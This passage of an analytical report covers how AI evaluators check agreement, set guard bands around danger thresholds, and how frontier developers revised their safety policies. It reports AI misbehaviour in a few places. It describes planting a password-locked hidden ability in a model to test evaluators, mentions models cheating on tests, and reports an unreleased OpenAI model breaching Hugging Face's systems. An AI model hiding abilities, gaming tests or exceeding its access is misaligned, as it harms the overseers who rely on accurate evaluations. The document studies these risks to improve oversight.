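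An error in that direction could lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model just after a new training method had made it much more capable. Judged comparison is therefore better suited to deciding which models need harder tests first. Developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning, which can make the estimates worse. On coding tasks, however, the judge still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

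## Checking that evaluators agree, and deciding near the threshold

Two evaluators can run the same valid tasks on the same model and still reach different verdicts. Laboratories that test drinking water or blood face the same problem, and they check for it with regular comparisons called proficiency tests. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run these comparisons, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics.

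The organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, such as water containing a little lead. It first tests several portions to make sure that they are alike and won't change during the comparison. Each laboratory measures its portion by its usual method and reports the result without seeing anyone else's. The organiser then compares each result $x$ with an agreed value $X$:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

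Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation the organiser allows, which the organiser should choose beforehand based on how accurate the results need to be. A $z$ between −2 and 2 is acceptable. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and at 3 or more the laboratory has to find the cause.

### A frozen model as the sample

For AI evaluators, the sample is a frozen reference model. An open-weight model is the safest choice because every evaluator can run the same file and confirm that nobody has altered it. The evaluators also have to agree on quantization, the rounding of a model's weights to save memory, since copies rounded differently are in effect different samples. If they use the model through a company's servers, the organiser should run a few tasks at the start and end of the comparison to check that nothing has changed.

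The reference model should score near the cut score. Evaluators who agree about a weak model may disagree about one that can almost finish the tasks, because a tight budget lowers the stronger model's score more. Each evaluator should follow the procedure it would use for a real verdict. If it takes special care for the comparison, the results will reflect its best testing rather than its usual testing.

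Suppose four evaluators run the same test on a reference model, and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 3 points. The median score is 59%.

| Evaluator | Score | Difference from median | z | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | −1 | −0.3 | None |
| B | 61% | +2 | +0.7 | None |
| C | 60% | +1 | +0.3 | None |
| D | 49% | −10 | −3.3 | Find the cause |

The organiser uses the median because D's score would shift a mean towards itself. The mean is 57%, which would give D a $z$ of −2.7 and only a warning. A median of four scores is also uncertain, by about 1.4 points here. ISO 13528 allows for this by including that uncertainty in the denominator, which changes D's $z$ to −3.0, just enough that D still has to investigate.

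D can look for the cause by swapping one component at a time. It first sends its saved answers to A. If A's grader gives them 58%, the two evaluators grade differently. If A's grader also gives them 49%, D reruns some of the tasks with A's budget, then with A's harness, and reads the transcripts of tasks that A's runs passed and D's failed.

If D had measured 71%, the median would have been 60.5% and D's $z$ would have been +3.5, so the organiser would also have asked for an explanation. In water testing, a result that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low, but an AI evaluator with an unusually high score may have elicited more from the model than the others did. In that case, the other three scores would be too low, and D's would be the best evidence of what the model can do.

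### When everyone agrees on a wrong score

A consensus value can't reveal a mistake that all the evaluators share. The network of government AI institutes found some mistakes of this kind in the same joint exercise that produced the earlier results on token limits and AI judges. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia began the hacking tests with the same settings and the same two test sets. Seah and colleagues describe a task that required downloading a file. The test environment couldn't find the web address, so both models failed all ten attempts, although the file opened normally in a browser. The instructions for another task called a file `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`, which caused four failures in ten attempts.

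A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and a stronger model might have worked around the faults. Still, evaluators using this environment could all have agreed on a score that was too low.

Repeated results from one source have the same weakness. In Costa's audit of the evidence on frontier AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results come from METR's time-horizon programme, and Costa warns that their errors can be correlated because they share tasks and protocols. If four evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their results is only about as reliable as the average from 1.6 independent evaluators.

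The organiser of a water test can add a known amount of lead to the sample and check laboratories' results against that amount instead of their consensus. Nobody knows a frontier model's true ability in advance, but an organiser can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser then knows what the model can do with the password and can see which evaluators uncover the ability without it. It can test scoring separately by giving evaluators answers with known faults. One evaluator can also write its own tasks for the same threshold. If it reaches the same verdict, that is better evidence than another run of the shared test.

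### What the joint government tests found

The closest thing to a proficiency test so far is a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each ran the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on public tests. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions. The SQuAD2.0 score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

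| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Method on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, first reported as 89.9% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results differed by more than five points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to token limits and to how the software extracted the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the US score. The UK score stayed about 1.5 points lower, possibly because the UK institute had used different worked examples from the other two.

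If the allowed standard deviation had been 3 points, nobody would have had to investigate this error, because Singapore's first score was only 4.9 points below the median, a $z$ of −1.6. Yet the error made the model appear to get 10.1% of the questions wrong instead of 3.8%. Scores have less room to vary near the top of the scale, so the organiser should allow a smaller spread there.

The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The US institute spent more time improving its prompts and scored 9.4 points higher than the UK institute. Only the US result would have exceeded a threshold of 80. It was also the furthest from the median, so an organiser who treated the median as the truth would have questioned the best evidence of what the model could do.

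The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but standardizing prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. Evaluators who adjust their protocol as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This advice would help with both disagreements in the pilot. However, the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no rule for choosing between 73.3 and 82.7.

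The network's later exercises give less evidence about whether evaluators agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduces the second exercise, a study of how results change with the language of the test. In the third exercise's hacking tests, the institutes checked that their setups matched, then split the variations between them. This let them cover more settings, but the published results combine their runs and don't show how much scores differed between institutes.

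Joint tests by the UK and US governments don't measure agreement either. The two countries' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests", and the US standards agency, NIST, uses the same phrase for their joint test of OpenAI's o1, released that December. Dividing the work makes sense when evaluators have only a short time with a model before its release. But if one institute had made an error like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K result, the other would have had no matching score to compare with it.

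A small set of shared tasks would help, provided each institute ran it several times. Suppose two institutes each run the same 50 tasks once, and chance alone gives them different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks. The gap between their scores would have a standard error of 6.3 points, so they could miss a real difference of 10 points. If each institute ran the tasks five times, the standard error would fall to 2.8 points.

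### Developers testing each other, and the public record

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. The tests mostly concerned behaviour, such as resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI said the companies weren't aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons because each knew its own models better.

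The exchange gave each company's models an outside examiner, but it didn't show whether the two examiners would have given the same model the same score, because each company used its own tests. The companies would also have needed a common scoring rule. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which models did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

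Results that evaluators publish separately can also disagree. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database that covers more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks and keeps conflicting results side by side. LLaMA 65B, for example, has MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because evaluators used different harnesses. That gap is about five times the 3 points allowed in the four-evaluator example.

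Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results question by question. On one test, they couldn't compare any results because the two runs had selected different questions. Both runs followed the same instructions, but the order of the data had changed. On another, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and the remaining differences were consistent with chance.

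Two evaluators can also use the same name for different measures. One example is perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for common benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when the software averages the prediction error over tokens, and 8.79 when it averages the same total error over words. Anyone who compared the per-word figure with another developer's per-token figure would greatly underrate the model.

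Outsiders often can't trace such disagreements because the records are incomplete. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of results included the temperature setting, 23% the token limit and 27% the service that ran the model. Evaluators who will have to defend a verdict should therefore agree before they start that they will exchange logs.

### How low a score clears a model

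Once evaluators know how much their results vary, they can calculate how wide a guard band must be. Suppose the cut score is 60% and an evaluator has estimated three standard uncertainties.

| Source of uncertainty | Size | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one evaluator | 3 points | Variation between tasks and between repeated runs |
| Between evaluators | 2.5 points | Past comparisons on reference models |
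| Link from the old test | 1.5 points | Spread of the anchor tasks or reference models |

If the three are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

A model exactly at the threshold would score above $60 - 1.645 \times 4.2$, or about 53%, in 95% of evaluations. The evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold only if it scores below 53%. A score of 56% isn't low enough, because a model exactly at the threshold would score 56% or less about one time in six.

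The 95% is a choice that should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the earlier example, where a missed danger was twenty times as harmful as a needless restriction, the highest acceptable chance of being over the threshold was one in 21, or just under 5%. The 53% line is therefore about right in that example if the evaluator has no other evidence about the model. If a missed danger were a hundred times as harmful, the line would be at about 50%.

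The margin can also work in the other direction. Police in many countries subtract a few miles per hour from a speed camera's reading before they fine a driver. This gives drivers the benefit of the doubt, whereas with a danger threshold the benefit goes to the people who could be harmed. An evaluator who wanted 95% confidence that a model was over the threshold would need a score above about 67%. Scores from 53% to 67% are too close to the threshold to show which side a model is on, and developers should expect their models to land in this range at some point as capabilities grow.

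A larger test narrows that range only a little. Four times as many tasks would cut the first uncertainty from 3 points to 1.5, but would raise the line for clearing a model only from 53% to between 54% and 55%. Disagreement between evaluators would then be the largest source of uncertainty, so the money would be better spent on another comparison on a reference model.

How the evaluator treats outliers matters more. The four scores in the earlier comparison have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, or 1.5 without D's. Using those figures for the between-evaluator uncertainty would put the line at 49% with D and 54% without. The evaluator should leave out D's score only if D has found and fixed the cause of the discrepancy, because an unexplained result is evidence that a competent evaluator can be ten points off. Four scores are also too few to estimate a spread well, so the evaluator should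 combine several comparisons and subtract the part of the spread already explained by chance variation within each evaluator's results.

### These tasks, or all tasks like them

The 3 points of uncertainty within one evaluator could describe either of two quantities. NIST AI 800-3, a US government publication from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the evaluator might have happened to choose unusually easy or hard questions.

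Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 270 tasks. Two-thirds of the variation in its results comes from some tasks being harder than others, and the rest from the model passing a task on one run and failing it on the next.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these 270 tasks | Standard error for all such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

Ten runs of each task remove almost all the uncertainty about these tasks but leave most of the uncertainty about the wider population of tasks. Similarly, Seah and colleagues found in the joint hacking tests that running each task ten times instead of five did not significantly reduce the uncertainty. An evaluator who needs a more precise estimate for the wider population usually has to add tasks.

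Whether extra runs or extra questions help more depends on the test. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the tables test, but their results varied more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the fallacies test, and extra questions would reduce it more on the tables test.

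Four evaluators who run the same tasks on a reference model need only the first kind of uncertainty to check that they agree, because an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers all their scores. To judge whether a model is dangerous, they need the second kind, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test. With ten runs and the other two uncertainties unchanged, the cutoff for clearing a model would be about 55% using the first kind and 54% using the second. The gap is much larger for a test of 30 tasks.

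An Angoff panel could in principle correct for an unlucky selection of tasks, because judges who see unusually hard tasks should set a lower cut score. That works only if the judges know which tasks are hard for models. When NIST and its collaborators analysed 22 models on GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. It's therefore safer to keep the wider interval even when a panel set the cut score for those exact tasks.

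NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Like item response theory, it estimates ability and difficulty together. It often gives narrower intervals for the larger population than a simple average, but it depends on more assumptions. An evaluator who uses it to clear an AI model should check whether the simple average gives the same verdict, and explain any difference.

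### Choosing between conflicting results

Even with a guard band, one evaluator may measure 51% and another 62%. The policy should specify in advance how to handle such disagreements, because once the scores are known, everyone can see which rule favours which verdict.

Averaging is suitable when the evaluators used the same setup and their scores differ only by chance, but it is a poor rule when one of them elicited more from the model. The three SQuAD2.0 scores average 77.8, so averaging would have put Llama below a threshold of 80 even though the US institute had shown it could score 82.7. A developer could also lower the average by adding evaluators who make little effort.

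Taking the highest credible score avoids that problem and fits the idea that any single result is a lower bound on what a model can do. But because of chance, the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true score is 53% and each evaluator's result has a standard uncertainty of 3.9 points. One evaluator would measure 60% or more about 4% of the time. With four evaluators making independent errors, at least one would do so about 14% of the time. This would give the developer a reason to invite fewer evaluators.

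The policy also needs to define "credible". An evaluator may get a high score because the answers had leaked or because the model cheated. The policy could require the evaluator to share its logs, have someone review the successful runs for cheating, and let another evaluator repeat a sample of those runs with the same setup. The verdict shouldn't rest on a high score that nobody is allowed to examine, but such a score is a good reason to keep testing.

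In adjudication, someone who ran neither test examines both and decides which result to rely on. Adjudication is the best way to handle errors like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K result, which neither an average nor a maximum would have corrected. But it is slow, and the adjudicator needs access to confidential tasks and logs. The policy should therefore name the adjudicator, set a deadline and say that the stricter verdict applies until the adjudicator decides.

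The three rules work best together. The evaluators first correct any errors they find. They then average repeated results from the same setup to reduce chance variation, and take the highest average among the credible setups. If they still disagree about which setups are credible, the adjudicator decides. For the Llama results with a threshold of 80, this procedure would use the US institute's score and put the model above the threshold.

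Scores from different tests can't be meaningfully averaged. If one test covers breaking into a network and another covers finding new software flaws, a low score on the second doesn't cancel a high score on the first. When either ability would be enough to cause the harm, a result above the cut score on either test should settle that the model has crossed the threshold.

### "We cannot rule it out"

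A developer whose model scores between 53% and 67% in the example can't tell whether the model is over or under the threshold. OpenAI was in a similar position when it tightened security around Astra in August 2026. Anthropic had made the same kind of decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not determined that the model required them.

These decisions put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. That is appropriate when the harm would be severe, and it gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because a weak test can't show that a model is below the threshold. A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of about 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, the evaluator would need 29 failures in a row to conclude that the model is below it.

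However, "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning unless the developer gives a probability. One company might use the phrase when it sees a 2% chance that a model is over the threshold, and another only at 40%. OpenAI gave no cut score for Astra's tests, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the model seemed in August or what result would have cleared the model. A more useful announcement would give the score, its uncertainty, the score that would have ruled out the model being over the threshold, and the date by which further tests should settle the question.

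For those further tests, the AI Security Institute has described three tiers. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days. If they give a worrying or surprising result, the institute moves to the second tier and spends one or two weeks on more careful elicitation and some testing by experts. The third and most thorough tier takes several weeks and can include trials with human participants. A result between 53% and 67% would be a natural trigger for the second tier. The institute says it doesn't yet know how often the quick tests miss something that the slower ones would find, so the score below which evaluators skip the second tier should start out low.

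A developer may still have no clear answer after the slowest tests. The institute considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe, and some thresholds concern events too rare to measure. If the answer is still unclear, the developer should keep the safeguards in place and set a date to review them. Removing them because the tests found no proof of danger would be like treating a score of 56% as if it were below 53%.

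## Revising a threshold openly

A developer whose models keep scoring close to a threshold may change the threshold because it has found a better test, or simply because it wants to release a model. Outsiders see a new number or a new paragraph either way, so the developer has to explain why it made the change.

A correction changes the test, the scoring or the cut score because the old ones measured the threshold badly. METR made a correction when it removed the error from its curve fitting. A clarification changes the threshold's wording so that everyone reads it as the developer meant it. A change in accepted risk means the developer will now tolerate something it would previously have restricted, or the reverse.

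We can tell these apart by considering how the developer would treat a model whose abilities are known exactly. If the developer had been applying the old rule as intended, a correction or a clarification wouldn't change how it treats that model, but a change in accepted risk could. A developer also accepts more risk if it keeps the same threshold but requires less protection there.

Some revisions are hard to classify because the developer has learned something about the danger. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level) once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced this trigger in October 2024 with a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that such abilities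 didn't need ASL-3 at the levels it first considered. Anthropic could say that it accepts no more risk than before and only has a better estimate of the danger. Outsiders can't check that without the evidence, so a developer should announce this kind of revision as a change in accepted risk and publish the evidence at the same time.

### Replacing 69% with 55%

In the example with four anchor tasks, a model exactly at the threshold would score 69% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Suppose the developer announces that safeguards will start at 55% on the new test instead of 69% on the old one. Safeguards would then start later, because a model expected to score 55% on the new test would score about 72% on the old one. The rule would still look stricter because the number is lower.

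In the announcement, the developer should first state what kind of change this is. The developer can call the move from 69% to 50% a correction, because the test is new. The other five points are a change in accepted risk, which the developer should announce and defend separately.

The developer then retests reference models under both rules. The table gives the expected scores of three such models, averaged over many runs.

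| Reference model | Ability, old scale | Old test | New test | Old rule (69%) | New rule (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 60% | 39% | Below | Below |
| Q | 1.6 | 70% | 52% | Above | Below |
| R | 2.0 | 77% | 61% | Above | Above |

Only Model Q's verdict changed. If the developer had retested just P and R, it could have truthfully reported that every verdict stayed the same. The reference models should therefore include some that score near the threshold. If none exist, the evaluator can calculate what a hypothetical model near the threshold would score.

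The developer should keep the cut score at 50% and use the guard band to account for the uncertainty, even if it could argue that 55% is within the margin of error. With ten models on each test and only four anchors, the new cut score had a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are consistent with 55% but also with 45%. Choosing a figure from the lenient end of that range is a decision to accept more risk.

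A change of wording produces no scores to compare, so it needs a different check. The developer can write short descriptions of a dozen systems, some of them borderline, and ask one group of experts to judge them by the old text and another by the new. If the first group disagrees among themselves and the second group agrees, the new text has probably clarified the threshold. If the experts within each group agree but the two groups reach different verdicts, the threshold has moved.

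For an overlap period, perhaps a year or one full model generation, the developer publishes the verdicts on every new model under both the old and new thresholds and follows the stricter one. This is expensive if it requires running two tests. If the old test has leaked, the evaluator can run only the new one and report the verdicts at thresholds of 50% and 55%.

The developer also keeps the old version available, including the tasks and grading program where they are safe to share, because even small edits can matter. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reworded part of a system card's section on AI self-improvement on the day it released the model. Later readers can't judge an edit like that unless somebody saved the first version.

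Finally, the developer records who proposed and who approved the revision, when they did so, and which test results they had seen. A cut score of 55% chosen before anyone tested Model Q deserves more trust than the same score chosen the week after Q scored 52%.

### What Anthropic changed

The table compares the old and new text for seven revisions by three developers. The last column gives the description that best fits each change, which isn't always the developer's own.

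| Revision | Old text, shortened | New text, shortened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months, or sooner after a large increase in scale | Correction, with more risk between tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | It need not stop sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised ones | More accepted risk |
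| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Commitments to delay depend on competitors | More accepted risk |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress into one | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Mostly clarification |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | Release at High capability with sufficient safeguards | Partly clarification |
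| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion has its own danger levels | Usage rules and monitoring cover persuasion | More accepted risk |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Levels for severe harm only | Adds lower levels for significant harm | Less accepted risk |

Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six after missing a deadline. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation. A rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is, so the change is arguably a correction. But a model can now improve for twice as long before anyone tests it fully. The same update dropped the requirement for a sixfold scaling buffer between current models and a threshold. The buffer had worked like a guard band, and Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates because nobody could say how large it should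 be. That uncertainty is a poor reason to have no stated margin, even if it is a good reason to distrust the sixfold figure.

The May 2025 change reduced the safeguards that ASL-3 required against theft by employees, in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that a model at its biology threshold becomes dangerous when many people get unguarded access to it, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It called the revision minor. No threshold moved, so someone tracking only thresholds would have missed the change.

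Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. For highly capable models, it commits to delays if Anthropic has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument. If a close rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic promises only to seriously consider a pause.

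Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. Its models had come so close to some thresholds that it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels, since the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

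GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic was open about the change, so the dispute is over whether the extra risk is justified. Two weeks before the update, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but warned that crossing it was getting harder to rule out. Opus 4.6 is therefore the first model whose treatment readers should compare under the two versions of the policy.

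Anthropic has since revised that research threshold twice. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective scale, the threshold requires about an 81-fold increase in one year. Anthropic says on its policy page that the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance, though in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the definition.

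The July revision dealt with AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose AI keeps progress at 15 points a year when it would otherwise have fallen to 7. AI has then roughly doubled the rate, but this doesn't cross the threshold under version 3.4, because progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic requires this because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

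Both revisions ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic may have intended the narrower meaning all along. Outsiders can't verify that, but they could check the verdicts reached on the same evidence under each wording.

The company revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, to match the threat more closely. Under version 2.2, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Under the current version, it meets the threshold if it could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars. The new threshold covers smaller groups but requires more capability from the model, so nobody can tell which version is stricter without applying both to the same cases.

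Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and marks the changed wording for most recent updates, though its page lists no marked-up text for version 3.0. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. This is a better record than most, but the rules for changing the policy don't require retests or an overlap period.

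### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a living document. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would refine its risk thresholds, and it published version 2 two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk one after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

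The two rules differ less than they seem to. The old rating for release took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could count as medium risk if its safeguards were good enough. Version 2 rates the capability first and then asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers this structure more sensible. But it objects that the framework doesn't say how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The clearer structure can still permit more risk if "sufficient" is undefined.

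OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. The company planned to rely instead on monitoring and on restricting political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing because the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. If such a model appeared, version 2 would no longer require OpenAI to stop because of its persuasive ability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, so anyone checking whether OpenAI has dropped a threshold has to read both documents.

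In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced another rewrite of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that models now pose risks during training and testing as well as after release. The company plans to cover both in the framework and to involve outside organisations.

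Some of the new rules took effect before the rewrite. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". This threshold is defined by a reference model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the framework would define it by describing a danger. It is easy to apply to a model that is clearly stronger or weaker than Sol, but it is unclear how it applies to one that is better at hacking and worse at biology.

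In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it still used the old High and Critical levels. As thezvi points out, there is no level above Critical for cyberattacks, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra get the same rating however much they differ. A revised framework could add a higher level. If it also changes the existing levels, OpenAI should rate Sol and both versions of Astra under both the old and new frameworks and publish the results.

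Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added "tracked" levels below the critical ones, so that the company would start managing some risks before they became severe. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security standard for models that could be misused.

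The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes both changes but finds the new levels vague. The two levels for biological and similar weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the framework doesn't define the boundary between them. It also doesn't specify who can block a release. Outsiders would therefore struggle to record who decided on a revision or tell whether it had changed a verdict.

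Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind change an "alert threshold" after a model reaches it. The company first assesses how close the model is to the critical level, and may update the threshold if the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable. This is a legitimate correction if the threshold was too sensitive. But a developer could make the same change when a model really was close, so it should publish the old threshold, the new one and the evidence that the model was far from the critical level.

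All three companies also allow their requirements to depend on what competitors do. Anthropic does this through its conditions for delay. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment doesn't increase overall risk. A rival's release can therefore change how much risk a company accepts without any change to its policy, so the public record of revisions should include each use of such a clause.

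### England's secret reference test

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, faces a similar problem with GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. Exam boards write new papers every year and use statistics to keep grades steady between similar groups of pupils. This prevents an easy paper from raising everyone's grades, but it can hide an improvement in what pupils know.

Since 2017, a sample of pupils has therefore taken the National Reference Test in English and mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. The questions are secret and stay largely the same from year to year. Each pupil answers only some of them, and item response theory puts the results on one scale. The test doesn't count towards anyone's grade. Ofqual uses the results, with other evidence, to decide whether exam boards should award more or fewer of certain grades that year.

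Suppose the share of pupils reaching the standard for a given grade rises from 70% to 72%, and the difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. The rise could be due to chance, so Ofqual might wait for another year's results. If the rise continued, awarding the grade to a larger share of pupils would keep the standard the same, whereas keeping the share fixed would make the grade harder to earn.

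An AI equivalent would need an organisation that doesn't develop models, probably a government institute, to hold the tasks in secret and run them on every new frontier model under the same conditions. It could also rerun frozen models each year to detect changes in the software, whereas Ofqual can't retest the pupils of 2017. If scores rose much more on the developers' own tests than on the secret one, that would cast doubt on the developers' tests. The secret test shouldn't decide the verdict on any individual model, because developers would then have a reason to train for it.

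The tasks would be harder to keep secret than school test questions, of which a pupil may remember one or two. A developer that hosts its own model could save the tasks sent to it, so the institute would have to run the model on its own computers or have a reliable agreement that the developer won't save them.

The test would also become too easy much sooner. School results usually change slowly, while scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, though faulty tasks make it unclear how much of that gain was real. The institute would need a reserve of much harder tasks, and would have to link them to the current tasks before models found the current ones too easy. It would have perhaps a dozen new models a year to test, compared with thousands of pupils, so it would also need frozen models to make the link.

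Even a perfect reference test would measure only the models. If hospitals' computer systems became easier to attack, the same ability would be more dangerous, but the test scores wouldn't change. Whoever revises the threshold would need separate evidence about the harm, such as results from laboratory trials or exercises against current defences.

### Fixed thresholds and adjustable ones

A developer gives up little by promising to stop at a level that no model is near. Once a model gets there, the developer may lose sales and its lead over competitors by stopping. If it is free to move the threshold, it can do so then. A fixed threshold is valuable because it still binds the developer at that point. Anthropic says its early policy led it to build better systems for blocking dangerous biology requests, because it needed them to meet ASL-3. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits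 the argument that firm requirements lead developers to build safeguards.

Fixed thresholds fail when developers misjudge the danger. If Anthropic's 2023 policy were permanent, it would still require ASL-3 for self-copying abilities that Anthropic no longer thinks need it. Setting a threshold too high would be a worse mistake, because nobody could lower it. Fixed thresholds also fail when nobody can meet the requirements attached to them. The developer then has to break or withdraw its promise, and may weaken achievable commitments along with the impossible ones.

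A company's leaders can amend a voluntary policy they approved, and Anthropic and OpenAI both described theirs as living documents. Only an outside authority, such as a regulator or a court enforcing a contract, could hold a developer to the original text.

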